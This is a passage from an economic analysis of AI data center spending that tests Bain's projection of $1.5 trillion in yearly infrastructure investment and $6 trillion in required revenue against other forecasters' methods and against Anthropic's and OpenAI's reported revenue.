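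Companies other than the hyperscalers are also building AI data centers. In Epoch AI's June data, Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was expected to have the most computing capacity of any site from July 2026. Epoch's list also includes sites owned by the neocloud CoreWeave, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Alibaba in China and G42 in Abu Dhabi. The 86 sites in Epoch's wider database account for only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing.

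China probably adds less to the spending total than its size would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Governments are another source of spending not included in the company reports. Bain says data center construction is spreading to new regions partly because of "sovereign AI mandates", under which countries want their own computing capacity.

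AI developers' spending is harder to count because many of them rent data centers. OpenAI uses data centers owned by Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and G42, while Anthropic uses sites owned by Amazon and SpaceXAI. Adding the rent OpenAI pays Microsoft to the price Microsoft paid for the servers would be double counting. OpenAI's own capital expenditure would belong in the total, as would SpaceXAI's spending on Colossus 2.

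Hyperscalers also lease data centers that others pay to build. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are ready in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are responsible for the remaining $33 billion or so. Fitzgerald was not sure whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its reported capital expenditure. Google has $152 billion of obligations, including leases that have not yet begun.

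The $780 billion includes about $195 billion that the five companies spend on things other than AI infrastructure, and it leaves out what everyone else spends on AI infrastructure. It would still match the worldwide total if everyone else spends about $195 billion in 2026, which seems possible, but the company reports can't confirm it. The previous section's rough adjustment of Gartner's forecast gave at most about $1 trillion, not counting buildings.

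### How fast spending would have to grow

Spending would have to grow by about 14% a year to go from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031. By Bain's own estimate, hyperscaler capital expenditure rose nearly fivefold in three years, which implies recent growth of about 70% a year. Epoch AI also calculates growth of about 70% a year, using the five companies' filings between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026.

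The $780 billion and $1.5 trillion figures differ in scope, but no reasonable correction for that brings the required growth close to 70%. The required growth is 21% a year starting from the five companies' estimated AI spending of $585 billion, which excludes everyone else's spending, and 8% a year starting from $1 trillion.

Bain's annual figures fit its total for the whole period reasonably well. If spending grew steadily from $780 billion to $1.5 trillion, it would add up to about $5.2 trillion between 2026 and 2030, near the bottom of the $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion that Bain projects for new capacity. To reach the top of that range, companies would have to spend much more in the next few years or start from more than $780 billion. The $5.2 trillion also has to pay for upgrades, so even the bottom of the range is slightly harder to reach than it looks.

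When spending reaches $1.5 trillion depends heavily on how soon growth slows. The table starts from $780 billion in 2026 and applies a constant growth rate.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | First year at or above $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Bain's figures for 2026 and 2031 | 2031 |
| 23% | Recent growth in the hyperscalers' operating cash flow | 2030 |
| 37% | Growth in 2027 if four companies reach $1 trillion | 2029 |
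| 70% | Recent growth in hyperscaler capital expenditure | 2028 |

The 37% rate has some support beyond Fitzgerald's judgment. The Next Web (2026) cites Reuters figures in which the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027. They spent about $440 billion in 2025, so they would spend about $975 billion in 2027. If spending reaches $1 trillion that year, growth would then have to fall below 11% a year to keep the total under $1.5 trillion until 2031.

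So $1.5 trillion could easily come two or three years early, which Bain's wording, "by 2031", allows for. The projection assumes that the boom slows down sharply rather than continuing at its current pace. ServerNews' *К 2031 году ИИ-индустрия должна приносить $6 трлн ежегодно* (2026) compares Bain's figure with a similar projection from the research firm Omdia, $1.6 trillion by 2030.

### Why Bain's estimate tripled in a year

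In September 2025, Bain estimated that worldwide demand for computing would reach 200 GW by 2030, and that meeting it would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year. Bain was inconsistent about whether the 200 GW was a total or an addition to what already existed. The text of Bain's chapter refers to "total global compute requirements" and puts total US demand at 100 GW. But the chapter's summary describes the US figure as "new demand", and Bain's press release also treats the 200 GW as an addition.

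Five years at $500 billion a year is $2.5 trillion. Bain was therefore allowing $12.5 billion per GW if the 200 GW was all new, or about $21 billion if it was a total that included about 80 GW already in existence. The 2026 edition allows $33 billion to $43 billion, so the higher price per GW is the main reason for the increase under either reading.

The amount of new capacity changed much less. It went from either 120 GW or 200 GW in the first edition to 150 GW in the second, so it rose by a quarter at most and may have fallen. The price per GW rose by more than half on the most cautious reading and may have more than tripled. Bain also added upgrades to existing equipment, which account for perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion of the new yearly figure.

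The 2025 price of $12.5 billion per GW looks too low for a data center full of AI chips. It is close to what Epoch AI and JLL estimate for the building and its equipment without computers. Bain presumably meant to include the chips, since it wrote about building data centers "with the computing power needed", but it may have assumed that they would be much cheaper or that fewer sites would need expensive ones. In that case, part of the threefold increase corrects an earlier underestimate.

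The five hyperscalers' estimated AI spending in 2026, $585 billion, already exceeds the $500 billion a year that Bain had thought the whole world would need. ServerNews took the tripling of Bain's estimate as an indirect sign of how much investment had grown in 12 months. Investment growth explains part of the increase, but the estimates of cost per GW suggest that Bain would have had to raise its figure even if spending had stayed level.

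Like Bain, other forecasters have raised their estimates. Wall Street's average forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited in The Next Web. The energy research firm BloombergNEF has also raised its forecasts of data center power. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reports that BloombergNEF expected US data centers to reach 194 GW by 2035, up from 106 GW in a forecast seven months earlier, which was 36% above the one before. For 2030, *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast* gives 118 GW, up 52% since December 2025. This US figure is about half the world total implied by Bain's model.

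### Power, chips and memory

Forecasters can also revise their estimates too far, and companies may be unable to build everything they plan. In June, Bain called electricity the bottleneck, even as shortages of chips and construction capacity eased. Bain wrote in its 2025 chapter that new power plants and transmission lines could take four years or longer. Companies can build data centers faster than that. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of power ranged from one year to 3.6 years, though some completion dates were still projections.

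Many planned sites are running late or have not started. According to the investment bank Jefferies, cited by ServerNews, only half of the US capacity planned for 2026 was under construction, and work had not begun on 80% of the projects due in 2028. Jefferies also expects limits on chip production to hold back new data centers over the next few years. In the October results, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries".

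Delays reduce spending in a particular year, but attempts to avoid them can raise the cost of each gigawatt. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that developers in the US and Europe are planning their own gas-fired power plants because of waits for grid connections. If electricity is short, the world could therefore build fewer new data centers than Bain projects and still spend close to $1.5 trillion, depending on how much of the power equipment Bain counts.

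Memory prices work in a similar way. According to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), Jefferies sees unprecedented pricing power among the suppliers of DRAM, the working memory in servers, because supply is short and only three global companies make it. Higher memory prices push total spending up as long as hyperscalers are determined to fill their data centers. If they kept to fixed budgets, they would get fewer servers for the same money.

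### Cash and credit

The companies' ability to pay limits spending more directly. A company's *operating cash flow* is the cash its business generates before any investment, and its *free cash flow* is what remains after capital expenditure. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow had been growing by about 23% a year, while their cash spending on property and equipment had been growing by about 70%. On those trends, spending would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow. When Epoch started the trend at other dates, the crossing point fell between the second and fourth quarters.

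The third-quarter results came close to that projection. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Epoch's trends for individual companies had projected that this would happen in early 2027 for Google and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, so both turned negative earlier than expected. One quarter's results can be unrepresentative, however. Google's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European Commission fine and a bill for inventory to support sales of its own AI systems. The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally still had combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier.

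They have been raising outside money to make up the difference. Axios reported in June that the five hyperscalers raised $255 billion by issuing shares and bonds in the first months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that one share sale by Google's parent company, Alphabet, brought in $85 billion. It also notes that all five are profitable and that all except Oracle hold large cash reserves. Epoch AI concluded in August, from a case study of Anthropic's expansion, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more AI computing. A single well-funded AI developer is a narrow basis for that conclusion, and Oracle would be a harder test because it lacks large cash reserves.

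Contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely. At the end of September, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than Bain's estimate of all five companies' capital expenditure for 2026. These commitments run over several years and include energy and inventory as well as equipment, so not all of them will become capital expenditure. But a company with commitments this large can't cut its spending to the 2024 level within a year or two, even if demand falls.

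Fitzgerald forecast $1 trillion in 2027, provided there was no "serious 'pacing' of the AI market". AI company leaders had been calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Such a slowdown could reduce spending on training, but companies would still need data centers to run the models they already sell.

Financing would be hardest if spending continued to grow by 70% a year. Growth to $1.5 trillion in 2031 would be much easier for the hyperscalers to finance. Spending and operating cash flow are roughly equal in 2026, so cash flow would need to grow by only about 14% a year to keep up, compared with its recent 23%. At 23%, cash flow would reach about $2.2 trillion in 2031, and the five companies could pay for the whole $1.5 trillion themselves with about $700 billion left over.

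## How $1.5 trillion of spending leads to $6 trillion of required revenue

Bain calculates required revenue by dividing capital expenditure by capital intensity. With spending of $1.5 trillion a year and a capital intensity of 0.25, the required revenue is $6 trillion a year. That is almost as much as Gartner (2026) expects the world to spend on all information technology in 2026.

The 25% is an assumption, and small changes to it move the result by trillions. Most estimates based on the costs of owning data centers and the return investors want put the required revenue at $3 trillion to $4 trillion for the same spending. That is well below Bain's figure but far above $1.8 trillion, the most that Bain thinks existing kinds of AI product could bring in.

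### Where the 25% comes from

In its 2025 chapter, Bain based the ratio on an analysis of cloud providers' "sustainable ratios of capex to revenue", without naming the companies or the years. Dina reports that the 2026 edition also follows cloud providers' trends, and 金融界 adds that Bain considers 25% ambitious but reasonable. Few industries spend a quarter of their sales on buildings and equipment, so "ambitious" probably means Bain sees the ratio as high. A lower ratio would require more revenue to support the same spending.

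| Capital intensity | Required revenue a year | Gap above $1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $10 trillion | $8.2 trillion |
| 20% | $7.5 trillion | $5.7 trillion |
| 25% (Bain) | $6 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| 35% | $4.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 40% | $3.8 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 50% | $3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 83% | $1.8 trillion | None |

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure is already well above 25% of their revenue. It is estimated at $780 billion for 2026, so they would need $3.1 trillion in revenue to keep the ratio at 25%. Their combined revenue was roughly $1.7 trillion in 2025, and growth of 15% to 20% would bring it to about $2 trillion in 2026. That would put the ratio at nearly 40%, up from about 26% in 2025. Amazon is still close to 25%, because its retail business brings in a lot of revenue for relatively little capital expenditure, while Meta is above 50%.

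Cloud divisions probably have higher ratios of spending to revenue than the companies they belong to. AWS spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. For that to be 25% of its revenue, AWS would need quarterly sales of more than $200 billion, roughly what all of Amazon sells.

Cloud providers spent 25% of revenue before the latest jump, and Bain assumes the industry will return to that level by 2031. Tunguz (2026), in *The 12x Bet on AI*, cites Bank of America estimates that the five hyperscalers will spend 90% of their operating cash flow on AI data centers in 2026, compared with a historical average of 40%. A decline is plausible because companies can't stay at 90% for long without borrowing or cutting something else. But spending could settle at 35% of revenue instead of 25%, which would reduce the required revenue by $1.7 trillion.

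### What the ratio leaves out

Capital intensity does not measure profit, the life of the equipment or the return on the money invested. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $100 million a year, spend $25 million of it on equipment and have other costs of $60 million. If both have done this for many years, annual depreciation equals annual equipment spending, and each makes a profit of $15 million before tax. The first company's equipment lasts three years, so it has about $37.5 million tied up in equipment, after depreciation, and earns 40% a year on it. The second company's equipment lasts 20 years, so it has about $250 million tied up and earns 6%. Both have a capital intensity of 25%, but investors would much rather fund the first.

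Bain also takes the ratio from cloud providers' revenue, which includes rent from AI developers, but compares the resulting $6 trillion with what consumers and businesses could pay for AI products. If developers keep half of what customers pay and pass the rest on, cloud providers receive $3 trillion of the $6 trillion, and their capital intensity is 50%. Customers would have to pay $12 trillion to bring it down to 25%. The problem is smaller for companies like Google, which sell AI products that run in their own data centers.

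### The $2 trillion requirement in Bain's 2025 report

Bain used the same ratio in 2025, when it estimated that $500 billion of yearly spending would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030. The requirement tripled in the 2026 edition because projected spending tripled.

The two shortfalls are harder to compare because Bain changed what it subtracts from the required revenue. In 2025, it subtracted the money customers could find in their budgets if they moved everything they spent on their own computers to cloud services and reinvested what they saved by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. It estimated those savings at about 20% of those departments' budgets. The total was $1.2 trillion, which left a shortfall of $800 billion. In 2026, Bain instead subtracted the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in revenue it expects AI providers to earn from existing kinds of product.

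The amount Bain could account for therefore rose by at most half, while the required revenue rose by $4 trillion, so the shortfall grew fivefold even though spending only tripled.

The 2025 calculation is also unclear in two places. In the press release, Bain described the budgets as those of US companies, but the chapter has no such limit. If Bain counted only US budgets, it compared them with a worldwide requirement and so overstated the shortfall. The chapter also describes the savings as going into "capital spending on new data centers". If companies put $1.2 trillion a year into construction, they would cover the $500 billion more than twice over. Bain presumably meant that companies would spend the money on cloud services, and that cloud providers would use part of it to build data centers.

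### Starting from the return investors want

Another method is to calculate the yearly cost of owning the data centers, then work out how much customers must pay to cover it. This cost, which economists call a *capital charge*, is depreciation plus a reasonable return on the money still tied up in the equipment.

Suppose that companies spend a steady $1.5 trillion a year, everything they buy lasts five years, and investors want a 10% annual return. After five years, depreciation is also $1.5 trillion a year, because each of the last five years' purchases loses a fifth of its original value. Those purchases cost $7.5 trillion in total. They range from new to nearly worn out, so on average they have lost half their value, and the net stock is $3.75 trillion. A 10% return on that is $375 billion. Adding depreciation and the return gives a capital charge of $1.875 trillion a year.

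Customers also have to pay for everything else that goes into an AI product, such as electricity, staff, research, marketing and the developer's own profit. If the capital charge for computing is half of the final price, the calculation is:

required revenue = ($1.5 trillion + 10% × $3.75 trillion) ÷ 0.5 = $3.75 trillion a year

The result is about $3.8 trillion, which corresponds to a capital intensity of 40%, about the same as the hyperscalers' ratio in 2026.

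Required revenue depends most on computing's share of the final price. It rises to $4.7 trillion if computing is 40% of the price and falls to $3.1 trillion if it is 60%. Bain's $6 trillion would be right if computing were about 31% of the price, leaving more than two-thirds for other costs and profits. That is possible in a business with large sales teams and research budgets, but it seems less likely for products that use a lot of computing for each customer request.

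The return matters much less. The requirement is $3.4 trillion at a 5% return and $4.1 trillion at 15%. Asset life also has a small effect as long as spending stays at $1.5 trillion. The requirement is about $3.5 trillion if equipment lasts three years and $4.1 trillion if it lasts seven, because companies that spend the same amount on longer-lasting equipment own more of it, and investors want a return on all of it.

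### Two investors' estimates

David Cahn, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, has applied a simpler rule since September 2023. The July 2026 update, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn 2026), starts with the chipmaker Nvidia's expected run rate for data center sales in the fourth quarter. Cahn doubles this to estimate the full cost of the data centers, then doubles it again to leave the cloud company and the AI developer a combined gross margin of 50%. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. According to Buteau, who collected Cahn's arguments, the first doubling reflects an estimate that chips are about half of the total cost, with the rest going to energy, buildings and backup generators.

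Cahn's result is $1.5 trillion, which implies a run rate of $375 billion for Nvidia. This is the total revenue needed from customers over the whole life of the equipment companies buy in 2026, or $300 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Bain's projection happens to be the same amount, but it is for yearly infrastructure spending in 2031.

Cahn's earlier estimates were $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. Adding these to the October 2026 estimate gives a cumulative requirement of roughly $3 trillion since the launch of ChatGPT. Cahn notes that a proper total would use actual revenue over twelve months instead of run rates, but considers $3 trillion about right.

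As a check, Cahn doubles the hyperscalers' expected capital expenditure of about $750 billion and gets $1.5 trillion again. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because a large part of that expenditure is Nvidia's revenue. Cahn expects the chip-based estimate to be too low in the future because memory is becoming more expensive and companies are buying more chips from Nvidia's competitors.

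If companies spent $1.5 trillion every year, Cahn's rule would require $3 trillion of revenue a year. The return-based method gives $750 billion more because it adds a 10% return on the net stock and doubles that return to allow for other costs. Cahn's rule doesn't add a return separately, so any return has to come out of the margin.

Tunguz, another venture investor, calculated in March 2026 how much revenue the hyperscalers would need to cover one year's AI spending, which was then $431 billion. Spreading that over five years gives depreciation of $86 billion a year. Interest at 5% adds $22 billion, bringing the yearly cost to $108 billion. Tunguz divided that by a gross margin of 60% to get required revenue of $180 billion a year. Depreciating the spending over three years instead raises the requirement to $276 billion a year.

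Dividing by the 60% gross margin works only if depreciation and interest come out of gross profit. Cloud companies normally count server depreciation as a direct cost, so it would have to fit into the other 40% of revenue. Dividing $108 billion by 0.4 gives $270 billion, compared with $180 billion when dividing by 0.6. Both figures cover only one year's purchases, so the required revenue grows each year that companies keep buying.

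### Why J.P. Morgan's figure is so much lower

J.P. Morgan published a much smaller estimate of required revenue in November 2025. According to a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, a 10% return on the bank's "modeled AI investments through 2030" would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity". That is equivalent to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user.

J.P. Morgan's revenue requirement is about one-ninth as large as Bain's, even though its spending path is close to Bain's. The bank modeled more than $5 trillion of investment over five years, with yearly funding needs rising from about $700 billion in 2026 to more than $1.4 trillion in 2030.

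The phrase "into perpetuity" may explain most of the difference. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion of the $650 billion for replacing worn-out equipment and paying running costs. Even if all of that went to replacement, replacing everything once would take more than 30 years, which is a reasonable life for a building but too long for a chip. If everything lasted five years, depreciation alone would be $1 trillion a year. The $650 billion makes sense only if the bank counts replacements and running costs elsewhere, or if by revenue it means something closer to the cash left after paying for them. It shouldn't be read as a more optimistic estimate of the same requirement that Bain puts at $6 trillion.

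The scope also changed as people repeated the number. In January 2026, *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), an article for the bank's asset management arm, applied the $650 billion to "current AI investments", which are far smaller than the investments the bank had modeled through 2030. The spending estimates behind it are also out of date. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected the hyperscalers to spend $533 billion in 2026, about a third less than Bain estimated in September. In June, J.P. Morgan raised its forecast of total AI investment through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026). If required revenue rose in proportion, it would now be about $700 billion a year.

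### Gartner's $8.5 trillion and the risk of write-downs

On October 14, two weeks after Bain published its estimate, Gartner (2026) estimated that the owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030. That revenue would cover announced capital spending, the cost of financing it, and a 12% return on invested capital. The figure is cumulative, so it can't be compared directly with Bain's $6 trillion a year.

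Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of business and consumer AI revenue attributable to those data centers over the same period. The cumulative shortfall is $4.9 trillion.

Gartner's spending forecast is higher than Bain's. Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports a total of $7.5 trillion including 2025, with yearly spending approaching $2 trillion by 2030. Gartner therefore expects spending to pass Bain's $1.5 trillion at least a year before 2031.

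Hong also reports that Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and that companies will book no more than 30% of it against the infrastructure. The $4.4 trillion is probably a yearly figure, unlike the $3.6 trillion, which is a total over several years. Gartner's November forecast puts AI spending outside infrastructure at about $2.8 trillion for 2026 and 2027 combined, so a total through 2030 should be much higher than $4.4 trillion. Thirty percent of $4.4 trillion is about $1.3 trillion, which is a plausible amount for the final year if the yearly amounts add up to $3.6 trillion.

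Gartner's requirement looks strict, because if owners have to cover all their capital spending by the end of 2030, chips installed that December must earn back their cost within weeks. A less strict calculation would count only depreciation through 2030. With a five-year life and spending that rises steadily to $1.9 trillion in 2030, depreciation comes to about $3.5 trillion. A 12% return on the net stock adds $1.4 trillion, for a total of $4.9 trillion before electricity and other running costs. Expected revenue would still fall short by $1.3 trillion plus running costs, compared with a shortfall of $4.9 trillion under Gartner's requirement.

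Gartner concludes from the shortfall that more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending could be exposed to *impairment* by the end of 2030, and more than $4 trillion through 2032. An asset is impaired when it can no longer earn back its cost, and its owner must then write it down (Dina, 2026, *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk*). If a data center is on a company's books at $10 billion but is now worth $6 billion, the company writes it down by $4 billion and reports a loss of that amount. No cash leaves the company, because it paid for the building years earlier. But the loss reduces reported profit and can alarm lenders, especially if the equipment is security for a loan.

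On the same five-year assumptions, companies would still have about $4 trillion of AI infrastructure on their books at the end of 2030. Gartner's $3.5 trillion is most of that, so it is better understood as the value that might need review than as an expected loss. Missing a 12% return does not by itself lead to a write-down. Under American accounting rules, companies first compare an asset's book value with all the cash they expect it to bring in, with no minimum return. A data center that earns 4% would pass that test despite falling short of the 12% return. Gartner's estimate also depends on companies continuing to spend at the current pace, and they could slow down if revenue fell short.

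The risk is much greater for neoclouds than for hyperscalers. Gartner thinks hyperscalers could plausibly fund their AI investments from their other businesses for years. Neoclouds have to earn the money by renting out computing power, a market Gartner expects to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. Gartner considers this growth too slow for most providers to recover their investment before newer chips replace the current ones, and predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

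The last column of the table applies each method to a steady $1.5 trillion of spending a year.

| Method | Published figure | Yearly or cumulative | Investment behind it | Revenue a year for $1.5 trillion of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | $6 trillion | Yearly, by 2031 | $1.5 trillion a year | $6 trillion |
| 10% return, five-year life, computing half of price | None | Yearly | $1.5 trillion a year | $3.8 trillion |
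| Tunguz | $180 billion | Yearly, for five years | $431 billion in 2026 | $3.1 trillion |
| Cahn | $1.5 trillion | Total over the equipment's life | About $750 billion in 2026 | $3 trillion |
| Gartner | $8.5 trillion | Cumulative, through 2030 | $7–7.5 trillion | $1.7–1.8 trillion, to data center owners only |
| J.P. Morgan | $650 billion | Yearly, indefinitely | More than $5 trillion through 2030 | Not comparable |

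Gartner's result is close to the $1.875 trillion capital charge, which is also what data center owners need before counting the AI developers' costs. Bain's requirement is at least $2 trillion higher than any of the others.

### Can a growing industry spend more than 25%?

Young industries invest ahead of revenue, so the capital intensity (capital expenditure divided by revenue) of established cloud providers may be too low to apply to AI. The AI developers are an extreme case. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for around $100 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, mostly through Amazon and Microsoft, against combined revenue of $20 billion, a capital intensity of 500%. He expected the ratio to fall, since mature industries usually invest less than they sell.

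Under the return-based method, growth in spending lowers the required revenue. If spending rises steadily from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031, much of the equipment in use in 2031 will have been bought in years when companies spent less. Depreciation that year is then about $1.1 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, and the net stock is about $3.1 trillion. This gives a capital charge of $1.4 trillion and required revenue of $2.8 trillion, with a capital intensity of 53%. The objection is therefore correct, and accounting for growth cuts Bain's requirement for 2031 by more than half.

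But growth only postpones part of the required revenue. If spending then stayed at $1.5 trillion a year, depreciation would catch up with it over the next five years, raising required revenue by a third, to $3.8 trillion. An industry can use future growth to justify a high ratio only while it keeps growing. Bain projects that spending will grow by about 14% a year up to 2031, far below the recent 70%, so a young industry's ratio should be harder to justify for AI in 2031 than in 2026.

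### Spending that earns money without AI sales

Some AI infrastructure pays for itself without anyone buying an AI product. Tunguz notes that the hyperscalers use AI in search, recommendations and their own engineering, where it adds value through their existing businesses. If Meta's models choose better advertisements, for example, advertisers pay Meta more, and nobody records the increase as AI revenue.

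A dollar of savings covers more of the capital charge than a dollar of sales. When computing is half of the final price, a company needs $2 of sales to cover $1 of the charge, but only $1 of savings. If AI saved data center owners $200 billion a year, required revenue would fall by $400 billion.

To halve the $3.8 trillion requirement, owners would need more than $900 billion a year in savings or extra profit from their own use of AI, which is more than the five hyperscalers' entire capital expenditure in 2026. Only additional money counts, because existing revenue is already committed. Meta, for example, had a large advertising business before it built its latest data centers, and that revenue has to cover older equipment, staff and shareholder returns. Bain also includes some advertising in its $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, so anyone who subtracts advertising gains from the requirement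 should not also count them as revenue.

If a bank uses AI to cut the cost of customer service, data center owners benefit only from the part of the savings that the bank pays to its AI supplier.

### How long the chips last

Tunguz reports that most hyperscalers depreciate AI infrastructure over five years, although Google generally uses six for servers. Nvidia aims to release a new generation of chips every year. Critics of the longer schedules argue that a chip can become too inefficient to keep while it still works. This is most likely where electricity is scarce, because an old chip uses power that a new one could use to do more work.

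On the other hand, Tunguz points out that chips too old for training the most advanced models may still be valuable for running models that customers already use. If demand for computing continues to exceed supply, owners have good reason to keep using old chips after writing them off. The owners' true costs would then be lower than their accounts suggest.

Depreciation schedules are estimates of useful life, so they are weaker evidence of what hyperscalers believe about future revenue than Tunguz takes them to be. A company can expect a server to run for five years without having any particular view of AI sales in the fifth. Changing the schedule moves reported profit from one year to another, but it does not affect what the company paid or how long customers will want the chip.

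The equipment's real lifetime does matter, and its effect is clearest if the amount of equipment stays the same. The table shows what it would take to keep $7.5 trillion of equipment in use, which is what $1.5 trillion a year supports if equipment lasts five years. It assumes a 10% return and that computing is half of the final price.

| Actual life of equipment | Yearly spending to maintain it | Required revenue a year |
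|---|---|---|
| Three years | $2.5 trillion | $5.8 trillion |
| Five years | $1.5 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| Seven years | $1.1 trillion | $2.9 trillion |

With a three-year life, the return-based method comes close to Bain's $6 trillion only because it assumes yearly spending $1 trillion higher than Bain projects. If companies spent $1.5 trillion a year, they would own $4.5 trillion of equipment instead of $7.5 trillion. They would have 40% less computing to sell but would still need about $3.5 trillion a year in revenue, so each unit of computing would have to bring in about 50% more.

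## How much revenue AI earns today

End users will pay roughly $100 billion to $160 billion for AI in 2026, mostly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Spending on AI infrastructure that year is probably five to eight times as large. The revenue range is wide because large technology companies report AI sales together with other sales, and the same payment often appears in the accounts of two or three companies.

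### Which sales count

Whether the spending on AI infrastructure pays off depends on what end users pay, because that is the only revenue from outside the industry. Chip sales are the same spending, recorded by the seller. Cloud companies also collect rent from AI developers, but the developers must recover it from their own customers, and investors cover the difference until they do.

The overlap between suppliers' sales and end-customer revenue is large at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Adding the suppliers' sales to Anthropic's would give about $27 billion, although customers paid only $17 billion. One supplier is SpaceX, whose prospectus records a cloud agreement with Anthropic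 at $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. That is $15 billion a year in sales for SpaceX, but it adds nothing to end-customer revenue. The larger deals with Google and Amazon are harder to subtract because those companies report them only as part of bigger totals.

Anthropic's costs also help test the previous section's assumption that computing is half of the final price. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that compute and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from about 200% a year earlier. Sacra's figures imply 58% in the third quarter. But that money also pays for electricity and the cloud companies' profits, so the share that covers owning the data centers is smaller, perhaps well under half. If so, supporting $1.5 trillion of yearly spending would require more than $3.8 trillion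 in revenue.

A total for 2026 should use *booked revenue*, the revenue a company records in its accounts for a period. When sales are growing quickly, run rates are higher than the revenue booked for the year. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives a run rate of $68 billion, but the company booked only $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

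### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because they come from the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The company filed *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26 and added its third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

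OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not filed public accounts, so its figures come from people and documents that reporters consulted. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $6.7 billion in the second, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Its revenue had nearly tripled in a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

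| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter (estimate) | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 (implied) | 11.6 | 17.0 | 17–25 | 50–58 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (implied) | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.5–15 | 35–37 |

Anthropic's fourth-quarter range runs from no growth to a repeat of the third quarter's 47% rise. OpenAI ended September with an annual run rate of about $50 billion, which would bring in $12.5 billion over three months if it stayed level. The company expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. A steady rise to that rate would bring in about $15 billion over the quarter.

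OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, about 20 cents on the dollar according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

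Anthropic's method better measures what final users pay, since the customer paid $100 in either case. For investors who wanted to compare the two companies, OpenAI recalculated its run rate using Anthropic's method and got $70 billion instead of $50 billion. OpenAI also expects a run rate of $70 billion by December, but that is a separate figure. If the proportion is the same all year, OpenAI's customers will pay about 40%, or $15 billion, more than it books as revenue in 2026.

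### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

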